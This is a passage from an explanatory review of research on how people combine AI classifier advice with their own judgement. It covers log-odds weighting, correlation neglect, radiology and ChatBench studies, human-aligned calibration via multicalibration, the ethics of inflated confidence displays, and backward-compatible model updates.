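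The model measures evidence in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of this. If yes and no were equally likely at the start, and two sources have independent evidence, the combined log-odds are the sum of the two. With a weight β on the classifier, the person's final log-odds are

L = L_H + β L_A

where L_H comes from the person's own evidence and L_A from the classifier's. A weight of 1 gives the classifier's evidence its full value, and a weight below 1 discounts it.

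For example, suppose an officer thinks an applicant has a 40% chance of repaying, and the classifier gives 80%. The officer's odds are 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and the classifier's are 0.8/0.2, or 4. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so the combined odds are about 2.67 and the probability is 73%. If the officer gives the classifier's log-odds a quarter of their full weight, its odds count as 4^(1/4), or about 1.41, and the combined probability is about 49%. An officer who lends whenever repayment is more likely than not would lend in the first case and refuse in the second.

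### A belief that leaves no trace

Kong and colleagues show that a belief that the classifier is not very good does not explain the low weight when people treat the classifier's evidence as independent of their own and its probabilities as calibrated.

In their model, a classifier of capability τ produces log-odds that follow a bell curve. The curve has an average of τ when the true answer is yes, an average of −τ when it is no, and a variance of 2τ in both cases. The person may have the wrong idea of τ. Suppose they think it is t. After seeing log-odds of L_A, they compare how likely that value would be under each answer. The logarithm of the ratio is

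[(L_A + t)² − (L_A − t)²] / 4t = 4tL_A / 4t = L_A

The believed capability t cancels out, so a person should add L_A in full whether they think the classifier is excellent or mediocre.

If a classifier's confidence values are calibrated, its predictions at 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time, whether the classifier is strong or weak. A weaker classifier gives such high values less often. Two officers with very different opinions of the classifier could therefore make the same decision in every case, and we could not tell which officer had the higher opinion, however many of their decisions we observed.

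This argument depends on what the classifier shows people. If it shows only a label, beliefs about its accuracy affect decisions. An officer who starts with a 40% estimate that an applicant will repay, then sees the label "will repay", should move to 73% if they think the classifier is right 80% of the time, but only to 50% if they think it is right 60% of the time. The argument also holds only if the person treats the evidence as independent. In Kong and colleagues' formula for overlapping evidence, the right weight depends on the classifier's capability.

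They therefore define trust as a discount that people apply after working out what the evidence implies, and that doesn't reflect any belief. But people could also give the classifier low weight because they believe its probabilities are too extreme. An officer who gives quarter weight to a probability of 80% acts as if it were 59%. The officer may believe that 59% is the correct figure, or may believe the 80% but be reluctant to act on a machine's advice. To find out which, a researcher could ask the officer how many of the answers the classifier gives with 80% confidence turn out to be right.

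### Counting the same evidence twice

People and classifiers often look at the same documents or images, so their evidence is rarely independent. Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent, which counts the shared part twice. If a loan officer and a classifier each estimate a 75% chance of repayment based on the same payslip, the combined estimate should still be 75%. An officer who treated the two estimates as independent would arrive at 90%.

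Correlation neglect can turn accurate advice into a worse decision. Suppose the payslip makes repayment three times as likely as default, while some missed payments that only the officer knows about make default four times as likely as repayment. The officer's odds of repayment are 3/4, or a 43% chance, and the right decision is to refuse. The classifier uses only the payslip and gives a 75% chance of repayment. If the officer treats this as new evidence, the odds become 3/4 × 3 = 9/4, the probability rises to 69%, and the officer lends. An officer who gave the classifier a quarter of its full weight would reach a probability just under 50% and refuse. A low weight can thus protect people who would otherwise count the same evidence twice.

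Kong and colleagues define the overlap λ as the share of the classifier's evidence that the person already has. The person perceives an overlap of αλ, where α runs from 0 (complete neglect) to 1 (full awareness). The weights on the two sources are

w_H = (τ_H − τ_A αλ) / (τ_H − τ_A α²λ²)

w_A = β τ_H (1 − αλ) / (τ_H − τ_A α²λ²)

where τ_H and τ_A are the capabilities of the person and the classifier. When the two are equally capable, and the person is fully aware of the overlap and applies no discount, both weights are 1/(1 + λ). Two estimates of 75% then combine to 90% with no overlap, 81% with half and 75% with complete overlap.

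A person with α = 1 and β = 1 never does worse on average with the classifier than without it. For someone who ignores the overlap completely, the model gives three regions:

- **Impairment:** the person does best alone, because the classifier is weak and mostly repeats what they know.
- **Complementarity:** the person and classifier do best together.
- **Automation:** the classifier does best alone.

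The formulas give the size of these effects. For a person who is right 76% of the time and ignores an overlap of 90%, a classifier given full weight must be right about 74% of the time before it helps, and one that is right 65% of the time lowers the person's accuracy to about 75%. At half weight, the classifier needs to be right only 71% of the time. The harm to average accuracy is small in this example, although individual decisions may change a lot. Discounting also has a drawback when the classifier is more accurate. With an overlap of 50%, the classifier does better alone than with the person once it is right 80% of the time at half weight, compared with about 82% at full weight.

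*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also finds that informative advice can make decisions worse when people misjudge how much the advice depends on information they already have. Both models suggest that designers should favour systems that contribute what the user lacks. A bank might gain more from a classifier trained to catch the officer's usual mistakes than from one that is slightly more accurate overall.

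### Radiologists and chest X-rays

The best evidence from professionals comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 227 radiologists estimated the probability that patients had certain chest conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental setup, they also saw an image classifier's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers measured accuracy against the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

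The classifier was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The researchers estimated that an ideal combination of its probabilities and the radiologists' own would have been better than 86% of them. When radiologists saw the classifier's probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the classifier's narrowed by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Clinical history, which the classifier did not use, reduced their average error by 4%.

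The average effect combines gains and losses. The classifier's help improved accuracy when the classifier was confident that a condition was absent, and reduced it when the classifier was uncertain. It also made radiologists more accurate when they had been unsure, and less accurate when they had been confident that a condition was absent. People who combined the information correctly would not show this pattern, because extra evidence should not make them less accurate on average.

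To explain the results, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model that adds weighted log-odds, as Kong and colleagues' model does. They needed estimates from the same radiologist for the same patient with and without the classifier, so 33 radiologists judged each patient under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, and another 35 judged each patient first without the classifier and then with it.

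In the best-fitting model, the radiologists made two errors. They gave the classifier too little weight compared with their own judgement, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated its evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The first error cannot explain the harm by itself, because someone who makes only that mistake moves in the right direction but not far enough, so if the advice changes their decision, the new decision is better. The second error counts the shared evidence twice, which can push them past the right answer, as it did with the officer and the payslip.

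The radiologists' beliefs about the classifier are less clear. They had read about its performance and seen its output for 50 example patients, and only 16% of those surveyed at the end considered it inaccurate. A low opinion of the classifier therefore probably doesn't explain the low weight they gave it. Agarwal and colleagues do not decide whether the radiologists had a wrong mental model of the classifier or reasoned incorrectly from a right one. Training with more examples might correct a wrong model but not faulty reasoning.

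Given these errors, they calculate that a hospital should send most cases to either a radiologist alone or the classifier alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the classifier's output. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to both together. One possible remedy is to redesign the confidence values to suit the user's judgement.

### A quarter of the weight

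Kong and colleagues tested their model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants first answered alone, then answered again after talking to one of two language models. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people. Accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with help.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
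|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Person with the model's help | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Simulated rule for choosing between the two answers | 87.7% | 78.1% |

GPT-4o did significantly better alone than with a person, but the difference for Llama was not significant. The estimated weight β was 0.285, so people seem to have given the models little more than a quarter of the weight they should have.

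That figure needs careful interpretation because the researchers assumed participants had evidence they could not see. Kong and colleagues calculated each model's log-odds from its accuracy over up to 50 attempts at the same question, but participants read only one conversation. In about 62% of cases, the model was always right or always wrong on the question, which implies almost unlimited confidence, so the researchers had to cap the values. The estimate ranged from 0.22 to 0.37 depending on the cap. If participants could not tell whether a model was always right on a question or only sometimes right, we would expect a low weight even if they made perfect use of what they saw.

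The last row of the table supports this reading. The simulated rule chose between the person's first answer and the model's, using only the person's stated confidence and the model's record on the question. It followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the participants, and gained 2.6 points. With Llama, it did 1.4 points worse than the participants, who could read the model's reasoning and reject it when it looked wrong.

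The data are less informative about double counting. One estimation method put awareness of the overlap at 0.315 and another put it at 1, the maximum. The two methods also gave conflicting results on which model overlapped more with people's own knowledge. Kong and colleagues reject complete neglect of the overlap, whereas the radiologists behaved as if the evidence were independent. These two findings may not conflict, because the tasks and the form of the advice differed so much.

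### When one weight does not fit

Both models assume that a person gives the classifier's log-odds the same weight whatever they believed beforehand. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested this assumption with 377 participants. Each participant saw photographs of 160 faces and estimated the probability that the person pictured was over 21. An AI system then recommended "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimates. About half of the participants received information about the system's accuracy.

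A fixed weight on log-odds implies that people who are almost certain should move less than people who are unsure. If a recommendation multiplies the odds by 4, a person at 5% should move up 12 points, to 17%, and a person at 50% should move up 30 points, to 80%. On average, the participants instead moved furthest when the system contradicted a confident estimate, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it agreed with a confident estimate.

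A simpler rule matched these averages better. In one version, people move a fixed fraction of the way towards a belief that fits the recommendation. Someone who moves a fifth of the way towards 75% would go from 5% to 19%, but only from 50% to 55%. In another version, people keep their estimate if it already agrees with the recommendation, and otherwise move part of the way towards agreement. Both versions predicted new average responses more accurately than the model from the radiology study, whether or not participants knew the system's accuracy. But individuals varied, and fewer than half showed a clear point beyond which an agreeing recommendation no longer changed their estimate.

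The radiologists saw probabilities and these participants saw only labels, so the result does not refute the radiology model for classifiers that show probabilities. But it makes a single weight a risky measure of trust when a classifier gives only a label. A loan officer who is nearly sure that an applicant will default may defer to the classifier much more than one who is undecided, and an average of their weights would not describe either officer accurately. Researchers could measure how much the weight varies by asking officers for a probability before and after they see the classifier's answer, for applicants they find easy to judge and applicants they find hard.

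## Confidence values fitted to the user's own judgement

Showing radiologists a classifier's probabilities did not make them more accurate on average, partly because they combined the probabilities badly with their own judgement. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved that confidence values can themselves keep a sensible user from making the best decisions, even when perfectly calibrated, and showed how to adjust the values to suit the user.

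### The user's confidence and the classifier's

Their model covers yes-or-no decisions about cases whose true label is also yes or no, such as whether to lend to someone who may or may not repay. It has four main parts:

- **H** is the user's confidence that the label is positive, before seeing the classifier's. It has a few ordered levels, such as low and high.
- **B** is the classifier's confidence that the label is positive, from 0 to 1.
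- **T** is the decision, which the user makes from H and B.
- **U** is the utility, which depends on the decision and the true label.

If repayment is the positive label, a classifier that predicts default with 70% confidence has a B of 0.3. H can reflect information that the classifier lacks, such as what the officer learned from talking to the applicant.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational user follows a monotone policy. This means that if the user decides "yes" at some levels of H and B, they also decide "yes" when either is higher and neither is lower. An officer who would lend when both confidences are 70% would also lend when both are 80%.

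In economics, a "rational" person usually means someone who maximises expected utility, which differs from the meaning here. An officer who knew the true chance of repayment for every combination of H and B might do best by breaking the rule. But most people take confidence values at face value and would probably not discover such a policy.

### How calibrated values can mislead

Suppose a bank's applicants fall into four equally common groups. The officer lends if repayment seems more likely than not. Correct loans and correct refusals are equally good, and mistaken loans and mistaken refusals are equally bad.

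| Officer's confidence (H) | Classifier's confidence (B) | Applicants who repay | Best decision | Best monotone policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 60% | Lend | Refuse |
| Low | 60% | 30% | Refuse | Refuse |
| High | 40% | 20% | Refuse | Refuse |
| High | 60% | 90% | Lend | Lend |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated. Of the applicants it rates at 40%, half have a 60% chance of repaying and half have a 20% chance, which averages 40%. The applicants it rates at 60% repay 60% of the time on average. The officer's confidence is informative too, since 45% of the low-confidence group repay, compared with 55% of the high-confidence group.

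The best decisions are right for 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the four groups, or 75% overall. But an officer with a monotone policy who lends to the first group must lend to everyone, because no other group has a lower H or B. Lending to everyone is right only 50% of the time. The best monotone policy lends only to the last group and is right 70% of the time. The other monotone policies are right 45% to 60% of the time.

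A pattern like this could arise if the classifier relied on declared income and the officer had low confidence in applicants who seemed evasive. Evasive applicants with a high declared income might often be exaggerating, so within that group those who declared more would be less likely to repay. Among the other applicants, a high declared income would be a good sign. The classifier can't distinguish the two groups, so its confidence values are right only on average across both.

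Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many decision problems in which every monotone policy is worse than the best policy, even though B is perfectly calibrated and a higher H means a higher chance of a positive label. This can happen even when B is the exact probability given everything the classifier can observe, so training the classifier on more cases with the same features would not help.

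The theorem shows that such problems exist but not how common they are. The order of the groups matters only if it affects a decision. Suppose a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned. The officer should then lend only when the chance of repayment is above 80%, so the best policy would be to lend only to the last group. That policy is monotone, so the misleading values would do no harm.

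### Human-alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human-alignment. Confidence values are perfectly aligned with the user's confidence if

P(Y = 1 | H = h, B = b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | H = h′, B = b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

where Y = 1 means that the label is positive. In words, raising either confidence without lowering the other never lowers the chance of a positive label.

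The bank's classifier violates this condition twice. The first group's repayment rate is 30 percentage points higher than the second group's, although its B is lower and its H is the same. It is also 40 percentage points higher than the third group's, although the first group's H is lower and its B is the same. The larger of these differences, 0.4, is the maximum alignment error.

Real confidence values will rarely be perfectly aligned, so the full definition allows some error. Values are α-aligned if no violation exceeds α, after setting aside at most a fraction α/2 of the cases at each level of H. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that some monotone policy then comes within

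α × [u(1,1) − u(0,1) + 1.5 × (u(0,0) − u(1,0))]

of the best expected utility, where u(t, y) is the utility of decision t when the label is y. With perfect alignment, a monotone policy can match the best policy exactly.

If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the limit is 2.5α, so the theorem is most useful when alignment is already good. An α of 0.02 guarantees that the best monotone policy is at most 5 percentage points less accurate than the best policy. The bank's classifier has an α of 0.4, which gives a limit of 100 points and so guarantees nothing, although the actual loss is only 5 points.

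Alignment concerns only the order of the values, so aligned values can still be badly calibrated and leave the user to find the right threshold. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore recommend values that are both aligned and calibrated.

### Multicalibration on the user's confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez obtain such values with multicalibration, a method from research on algorithmic fairness. It requires confidence values to be calibrated within each of several groups as well as overall. In fairness research the groups can be defined by age or sex, but here they are defined by the level of the user's confidence, H. They prove that values calibrated to within α/2 at every level of H are α-aligned.

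One way to do this has four steps:

1. Collect past cases with the user's confidence, the classifier's confidence and the true label.
2. Separate the cases by the user's level of confidence.
3. Within each level, sort the cases by the classifier's confidence and divide them into bins of about equal size.
4. For new cases in each bin, display the share of the bin's past cases that had a positive label.

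At the bank, an officer with low confidence now sees 60% where the classifier originally gave 40%, and 30% where it gave 60%. An officer with high confidence sees 20% and 90% in the same two cases. Either officer can now lend whenever the displayed value is above 50%, and will be right 75% of the time.

The officer must record their own confidence before seeing the new value, because the value depends on it. Once the values are multicalibrated, the officer's confidence adds no further information. An officer who sees 60%, remembers their doubts about the applicant and refuses anyway counts those doubts twice, and will be right only 70% of the time. The theorem guarantees that a good monotone policy exists but not that users will adopt it, so the bank would have to explain that the displayed value already includes the officer's opinion.

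### Evidence from four tasks

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested their theory on 15,063 existing predictions by 471 people in the United States. The tasks were to identify the period of a painting, detect sarcasm in online comments, recognise a city from a photograph, and judge from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People gave their confidence before and after seeing advice from a "classifier" that was really an average of other people's answers with some noise added.

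People's confidence rose more when the classifier's confidence was higher, regardless of how confident they were initially. This supports the assumption that users treat confidence values as monotone. Their initial confidence probably matters too. In an exploratory analysis, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of initial confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting an AI recommendation that conflicted with the user's answer.

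The values were almost perfectly aligned in the city task, which was also the only task where people with advice did better than the classifier alone. The researchers see this as support for their theory, but the results of two other tasks make the relationship less clear. The last three rows of the table give AUC for ranking positive cases above negative ones.

| | Paintings | Census |
|---|---|---|
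| Maximum alignment error | 0.058 | 0.298 |
| Person alone | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| Classifier alone | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Person with classifier | 82.0% | 79.9% |

Alignment was much worse in the census task, yet people with advice almost matched the classifier there, while in the painting task they fell 4.7 points short. The classifier's lead over unaided people was also much larger for paintings, so not following its advice could reduce their performance more. A comparison of four different tasks can't separate the effect of alignment from the effect of this lead. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that they had not shown that better alignment improves decisions within a single task, and ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution.

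### A card game with adjustable alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then tested this in an experiment, reported in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*. In each of 24 rounds, the game picked a random card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, gave their confidence that the picked card was red and guessed its colour. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. They gained a point if their final guess was right and lost one if it was wrong, and each point was worth 12p.

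The AI's confidence was perfectly calibrated by design, so the researchers varied alignment by changing which cards participants saw. For example, the AI might give 60% confidence in red for two piles, one with 70% red cards and one with 50%. To reduce alignment, the researchers showed participants too few red cards from the first pile and too many from the second, so participants tended to be more confident of red for the pile where it was less likely.

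About 100 people played in each of four groups. The fourth group saw cards with the same bias as the third, but the researchers had used multicalibration to realign the AI's confidence values.

| Cards shown | Maximum alignment error | Measured calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the AI's value | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Biased towards the AI's value | 0.20 | 0.036 |
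| Biased towards it, AI's values realigned | 0.12 | 0.033 |

Among the first three groups, the one with the worst alignment had the lowest calibration error, so a developer who checked only calibration would have chosen the wrong one.

The researchers counted a guess as optimal if it matched the more common colour in the whole pile. When participants' first guess was not optimal, the first two groups switched to the optimal guess at least 15 points more often than the third. When their first guess was optimal, the first two groups kept it 1 or 2 points less often than the third.

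This is a large benefit, but alignment may not be the only cause, because the groups also saw different cards. In the third group, the cards were biased towards the AI's value, so the AI disagreed less often with participants' first guesses and gave them fewer chances to correct a mistake. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also calculated that the best monotone policy would have been almost equally accurate in every group, so the limit on monotone policies can't explain most of the difference.

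Comparing the third and fourth groups gives a fairer test of realignment, because only the AI's confidence values differed. Realignment raised the share of optimal final guesses by about 2 percentage points, whether or not the first guess was optimal. The evidence was strong for participants who started with the optimal guess but weak for those who didn't. Realignment seems to help, but much less than the first comparison suggests.

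### Learning from experience

Alignment might also help people learn how to use a classifier. A user who can't assume alignment has to learn the best decision separately for every combination of H and B. With four levels of H and 13 values of B, there are 52 combinations. With perfect alignment, the user has to learn only one threshold for each level of H, or four in all.

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, measure the cost of learning by regret, which is the total utility lost over T decisions compared with the best policy. For any learning method, there are problems where regret grows at least in proportion to

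√(number of levels of H × number of values of B × T)

With perfect alignment, they give a method whose regret grows no faster than

√(number of levels of H × T × log T)

so the number of different confidence values the classifier gives no longer matters.

They tested learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for thresholds had less regret than one that learned each combination separately, except on the census task. Alignment was imperfect in every case, but the algorithms needed only the weaker condition that, at each level of H, a higher B should mean a higher chance of a positive label.

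The learners were computer programs that remembered every case, so the results show how hard the problem is, not how quickly people learn. The method also assumes that the user finds out the true label after every decision. A lender doesn't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave such situations to future work.

### Displaying more confidence than the evidence supports

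Multicalibration changes the confidence values but keeps them calibrated. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) instead chose whatever values would lead people to the most accurate final answers, even if those values were false.

They started with a model of how people respond to advice, fitted to 7,871 responses on the same four kinds of task. People changed their answers only about half the time, so the model has two stages. The first predicts whether a person will change their answer, and the second predicts by how much. Both use the person's initial answer, the advice and personal details such as age and sex.

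The researchers then searched for the best way to transform the confidence. If A is the original confidence in log-odds, the displayed value is

g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp[−sign(A)(a|A| + b)])

where a and b are zero or more. The number a controls how quickly the displayed confidence rises with the original, and b sets a minimum level of confidence. The transformation never changes which answer the AI recommends. With a = 1 and b = 1, for example, 51% becomes 74%, 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%. The fitted version had a high minimum, which suggests that people tend to ignore advice that seems unsure.

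In new experiments, participants in the United States who saw the inflated values improved more on nearly all the tasks than those who saw the originals. When the researchers tried the same transformation on people in the United Kingdom, final accuracy was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities than with the original values. However, the advice on these tasks was much more accurate than unaided people (about 90% compared with 64% for paintings), so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped.

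*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite with a less accurate system. The researchers had 126 people identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and varied only the AI's average confidence.

| Average confidence displayed | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from advice |
|---|---|---|
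| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Both studies found that people follow confident advice more. This helps only if they were following it too little before. A designer who doesn't know this could easily make decisions worse.

### The objection to misreporting

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that "in our experiments, the AI can mislead the user" and say that their method is unsuitable for practical use. The main problem is that showing a confidence value implies that it is calibrated, so an inflated value misleads users even if it helps them make better decisions.

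Fitting confidence values to a user's judgement can also harm users who don't behave as the user model predicts. An officer who gives the classifier's evidence a quarter of its proper weight would need to see 99.6% to respond correctly to an 80% chance of repayment. A colleague who gave the evidence its full weight would take the same figure to mean that a fairly safe loan was almost certain to be repaid. The bank might also use the inflated figure for another purpose, such as setting the interest rate, and lose money as a result.

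Users are unlikely to notice miscalibration themselves. In Li and colleagues' experiment, only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on their answers. About three quarters then recognised it, but they also trusted the AI's predictions less and used good advice less often, so their results did not clearly improve. Telling users that confidence values have been adjusted therefore solves the ethical problem, but it may remove the benefit of adjusting them.

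There may be a better case for using uncalibrated values to train people. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed a type of cell associated with cancer. They practised with a classifier that was right about 94% of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw calibrated probabilities, most of them close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only labels.

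Only the first group became better calibrated. Their average calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where 0 is perfect. They became less certain in general but did not learn which cells were harder to judge. The cautious values suited overconfident novices, but might have been bad for people who were already too cautious. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing any change made for teaching.

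The same rule seems right for decision support. A bank could show loan officers the calibrated probability beside a separate recommendation to lend or refuse, and choose how strongly to word the recommendation after testing it on them. Li and colleagues' second experiment does not settle how officers would respond, because the researchers told participants that the AI's confidence was wrong, not that someone had adjusted a recommendation to help them.

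### When the user's confidence changes

Both approaches need information about the user. Vodrahalli and colleagues' method requires knowledge of how people respond to advice. Multicalibration instead requires the true label of each past case and how confident the user was in that case before seeing the classifier's value.

Fitting the confidence values can take many cases. To realign the card game's AI, the researchers used about 6,200 games played by 260 other people. They also knew the exact share of red cards in every pile, which gives more information than a single outcome. A bank would know only whether each borrower repaid. To get enough cases, it would probably have to pool data from many officers, although they may differ in what they call "high" or "low" confidence. Officers might also report their confidence carelessly, which would affect both the new values and any test of alignment.

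Another difficulty is that the classifier can change the user's confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 270 people predicted other people's incomes, first alone, then with an AI and then alone again. Their confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it and remained closer to the AI's afterwards. The shift was smaller when they learned after each decision whether they had been right. The novices in the blood-cell experiment also changed their confidence after a single session.

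In the example of the four groups of loan applicants, realigning the values could backfire if it made officers more confident. Suppose they then reported "high" for half of the applicants they would once have rated "low". The software would display 20% for some applicants who repay 60% of the time, and 90% for some who repay 30% of the time. Officers who followed the display would be right 67.5% of the time, down from 75%.

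Officers using the best monotone policy with the original values would also fall, from 70% to 65%. Realignment would therefore still help, but by 2.5 points instead of 5. The new values would no longer be calibrated, because only 70% of the applicants displayed at 90% would repay.

The bank could check for this by comparing recently displayed values with outcomes at each level of officer confidence, and recalculate the values when the two stopped matching. But outcomes arrive slowly, so officers' confidence might have changed again before the bank had collected enough.

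## Updating and training a classifier around the user's expectations

Adjusting a classifier's confidence values does not change its answers, but retraining it can. Developers retrain classifiers when they have more data or when conditions change. A new version may be more accurate overall but fail on cases where users had learned to trust the old one.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. A shorter version of the paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, gives the example of a doctor whose classifier predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The classifier is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor knows she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors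 and may act on them.

### Compatibility

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to mental models. An update is locally compatible with a user if the new version is right on every case where the user trusted the old version and the old version was right. It is globally compatible if the new version is right on every case the old one got right, whatever any user believes. Few updates will achieve this, so the researchers measure how close an update comes:

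C(h₁, h₂) = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases. The user knows which 80, follows the classifier on those, and decides the other 20 alone, getting 70% of them right. The team gets 80 + 14 = 94 cases right. The new version is right on 90 cases: 72 of the original 80 and 18 of the other 20. Its compatibility is 72/80 = 0.9. If the user's habits don't change, the team gets only 72 + 14 = 86 cases right.

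The table compares this update with one that is also right on 90 cases but makes no new errors. For both updates, the user is assumed to have a 70% chance of being right on any case they decide alone.

| Version | User keeps old habits | User always follows it | User learns exactly where it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 94 | 80 | 94 |
| New, compatibility 0.9 | 86 | 90 | 97 |
| New, compatibility 1 | 94 | 90 | 97 |

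The fully compatible update does no harm, but it brings no benefit until the user revises their beliefs. Compatibility can preserve a belief that has become false. In this case, the user still ignores the classifier on the 20 cases where the old version failed, although the new version is right on half of them.

A compatibility score of 0.9 is close to the lowest possible here, 0.875, which would occur if all ten of the new version's errors fell on the 80 cases the old version got right. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, we would expect a score of exactly 0.9, the same as the new version's accuracy. Developers should therefore compare the score with that accuracy before they call an update compatible.

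The score can also raise a false alarm, because it counts new errors on cases where users never followed the classifier. Suppose the bank's new classifier is right on 196 of 200 salaried applicants, including all 190 that the old one got right. It is still right on 50 of the 100 self-employed applicants, but on a different 50. Its compatibility is only 190/240, or 0.79, yet an officer who follows it only on salaried applicants now gets 266 decisions right, up from 260. Local compatibility would avoid this false alarm, but developers would need to know each officer's mental model to measure it.

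### A penalty for new errors

In ordinary training, the loss L on each case is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. This loss ignores the old version. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

L_c = L + λ_c × D

where D equals L if the old version got the case right, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ_c controls how much extra the classifier loses for new errors. At 0, training is the same as before. At 2, a case that the old version got right counts three times as much as one it got wrong. If the new classifier gives the true label a probability of 60%, for example, the loss is about 0.51 on a case the old version got wrong and 1.53 on a case it got right.

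The researchers also tried penalising the new classifier for departing from the old one's probabilities, either on every case or only where the old one was right. Both methods did worse than the penalty for new errors, because they trained the new classifier to copy the probabilities of a less accurate and less well calibrated one.

### The effect on players

To test whether compatibility matters to people, Bansal and colleagues used their assembly-line game with the assistant Marvin. Halfway through each player's 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the condition under which Marvin made errors stayed the same. For another, it narrowed, for example from "blue and square" to "small, blue and square", so the update added no new errors. For a third group, the new condition included objects that Marvin had previously got right.

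Compatible updates raised the team's score. After the incompatible update, teams' scores fell below what they would have been with the old, less accurate Marvin, because players had to learn a new error boundary. Scores stabilised as players learned it.

The payoffs made this result more likely. A perfect player would earn 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds. Accepting one new error would cost 16 cents and cancel that gain. The experiment shows that a more accurate classifier can make a team perform worse, but updates with larger benefits might be worth some disruption.

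### Three high-stakes datasets

The researchers then checked whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones.

| Task | Type of classifier | Old AUC | New AUC | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
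| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every update improved the AUC, but none came close to full compatibility. When the researchers added the penalty and gradually raised λ_c, compatibility at first improved with little loss of performance, but raising λ_c further reduced performance more. A developer could therefore often choose a somewhat more compatible classifier that performs nearly as well. The updates were unusually large, though, because the new classifiers had 25 times as much data as the old ones. A routine retraining might change fewer answers.

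The score of 0.40 also depends partly on the thresholds the classifiers used to separate positive from negative predictions. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) shows that two versions of a classifier can rank every patient correctly and still have a compatibility of 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on the new version's threshold. This matters in hospitals, where surgeons may each apply their own threshold to the same risk score.

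Ötles and colleagues instead compare pairs of patients with different outcomes. Their measure is the share of pairs ranked correctly by the old version that the new version also ranks correctly. It can't be lower than

(old AUC + new AUC − 1) / old AUC

as long as the new AUC is at least as high as the old one and both exceed 0.5. For the logistic regressions that predict death in hospital, this gives a minimum of about 0.66. Most of the old version's correct rankings must therefore have survived an update with a compatibility of 0.40. Ötles and colleagues also built their measure into training. On similar hospital data, this raised rank-based compatibility by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035) compared with standard methods of choosing an update, without a significant loss of AUC.

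### Regressions since 2025
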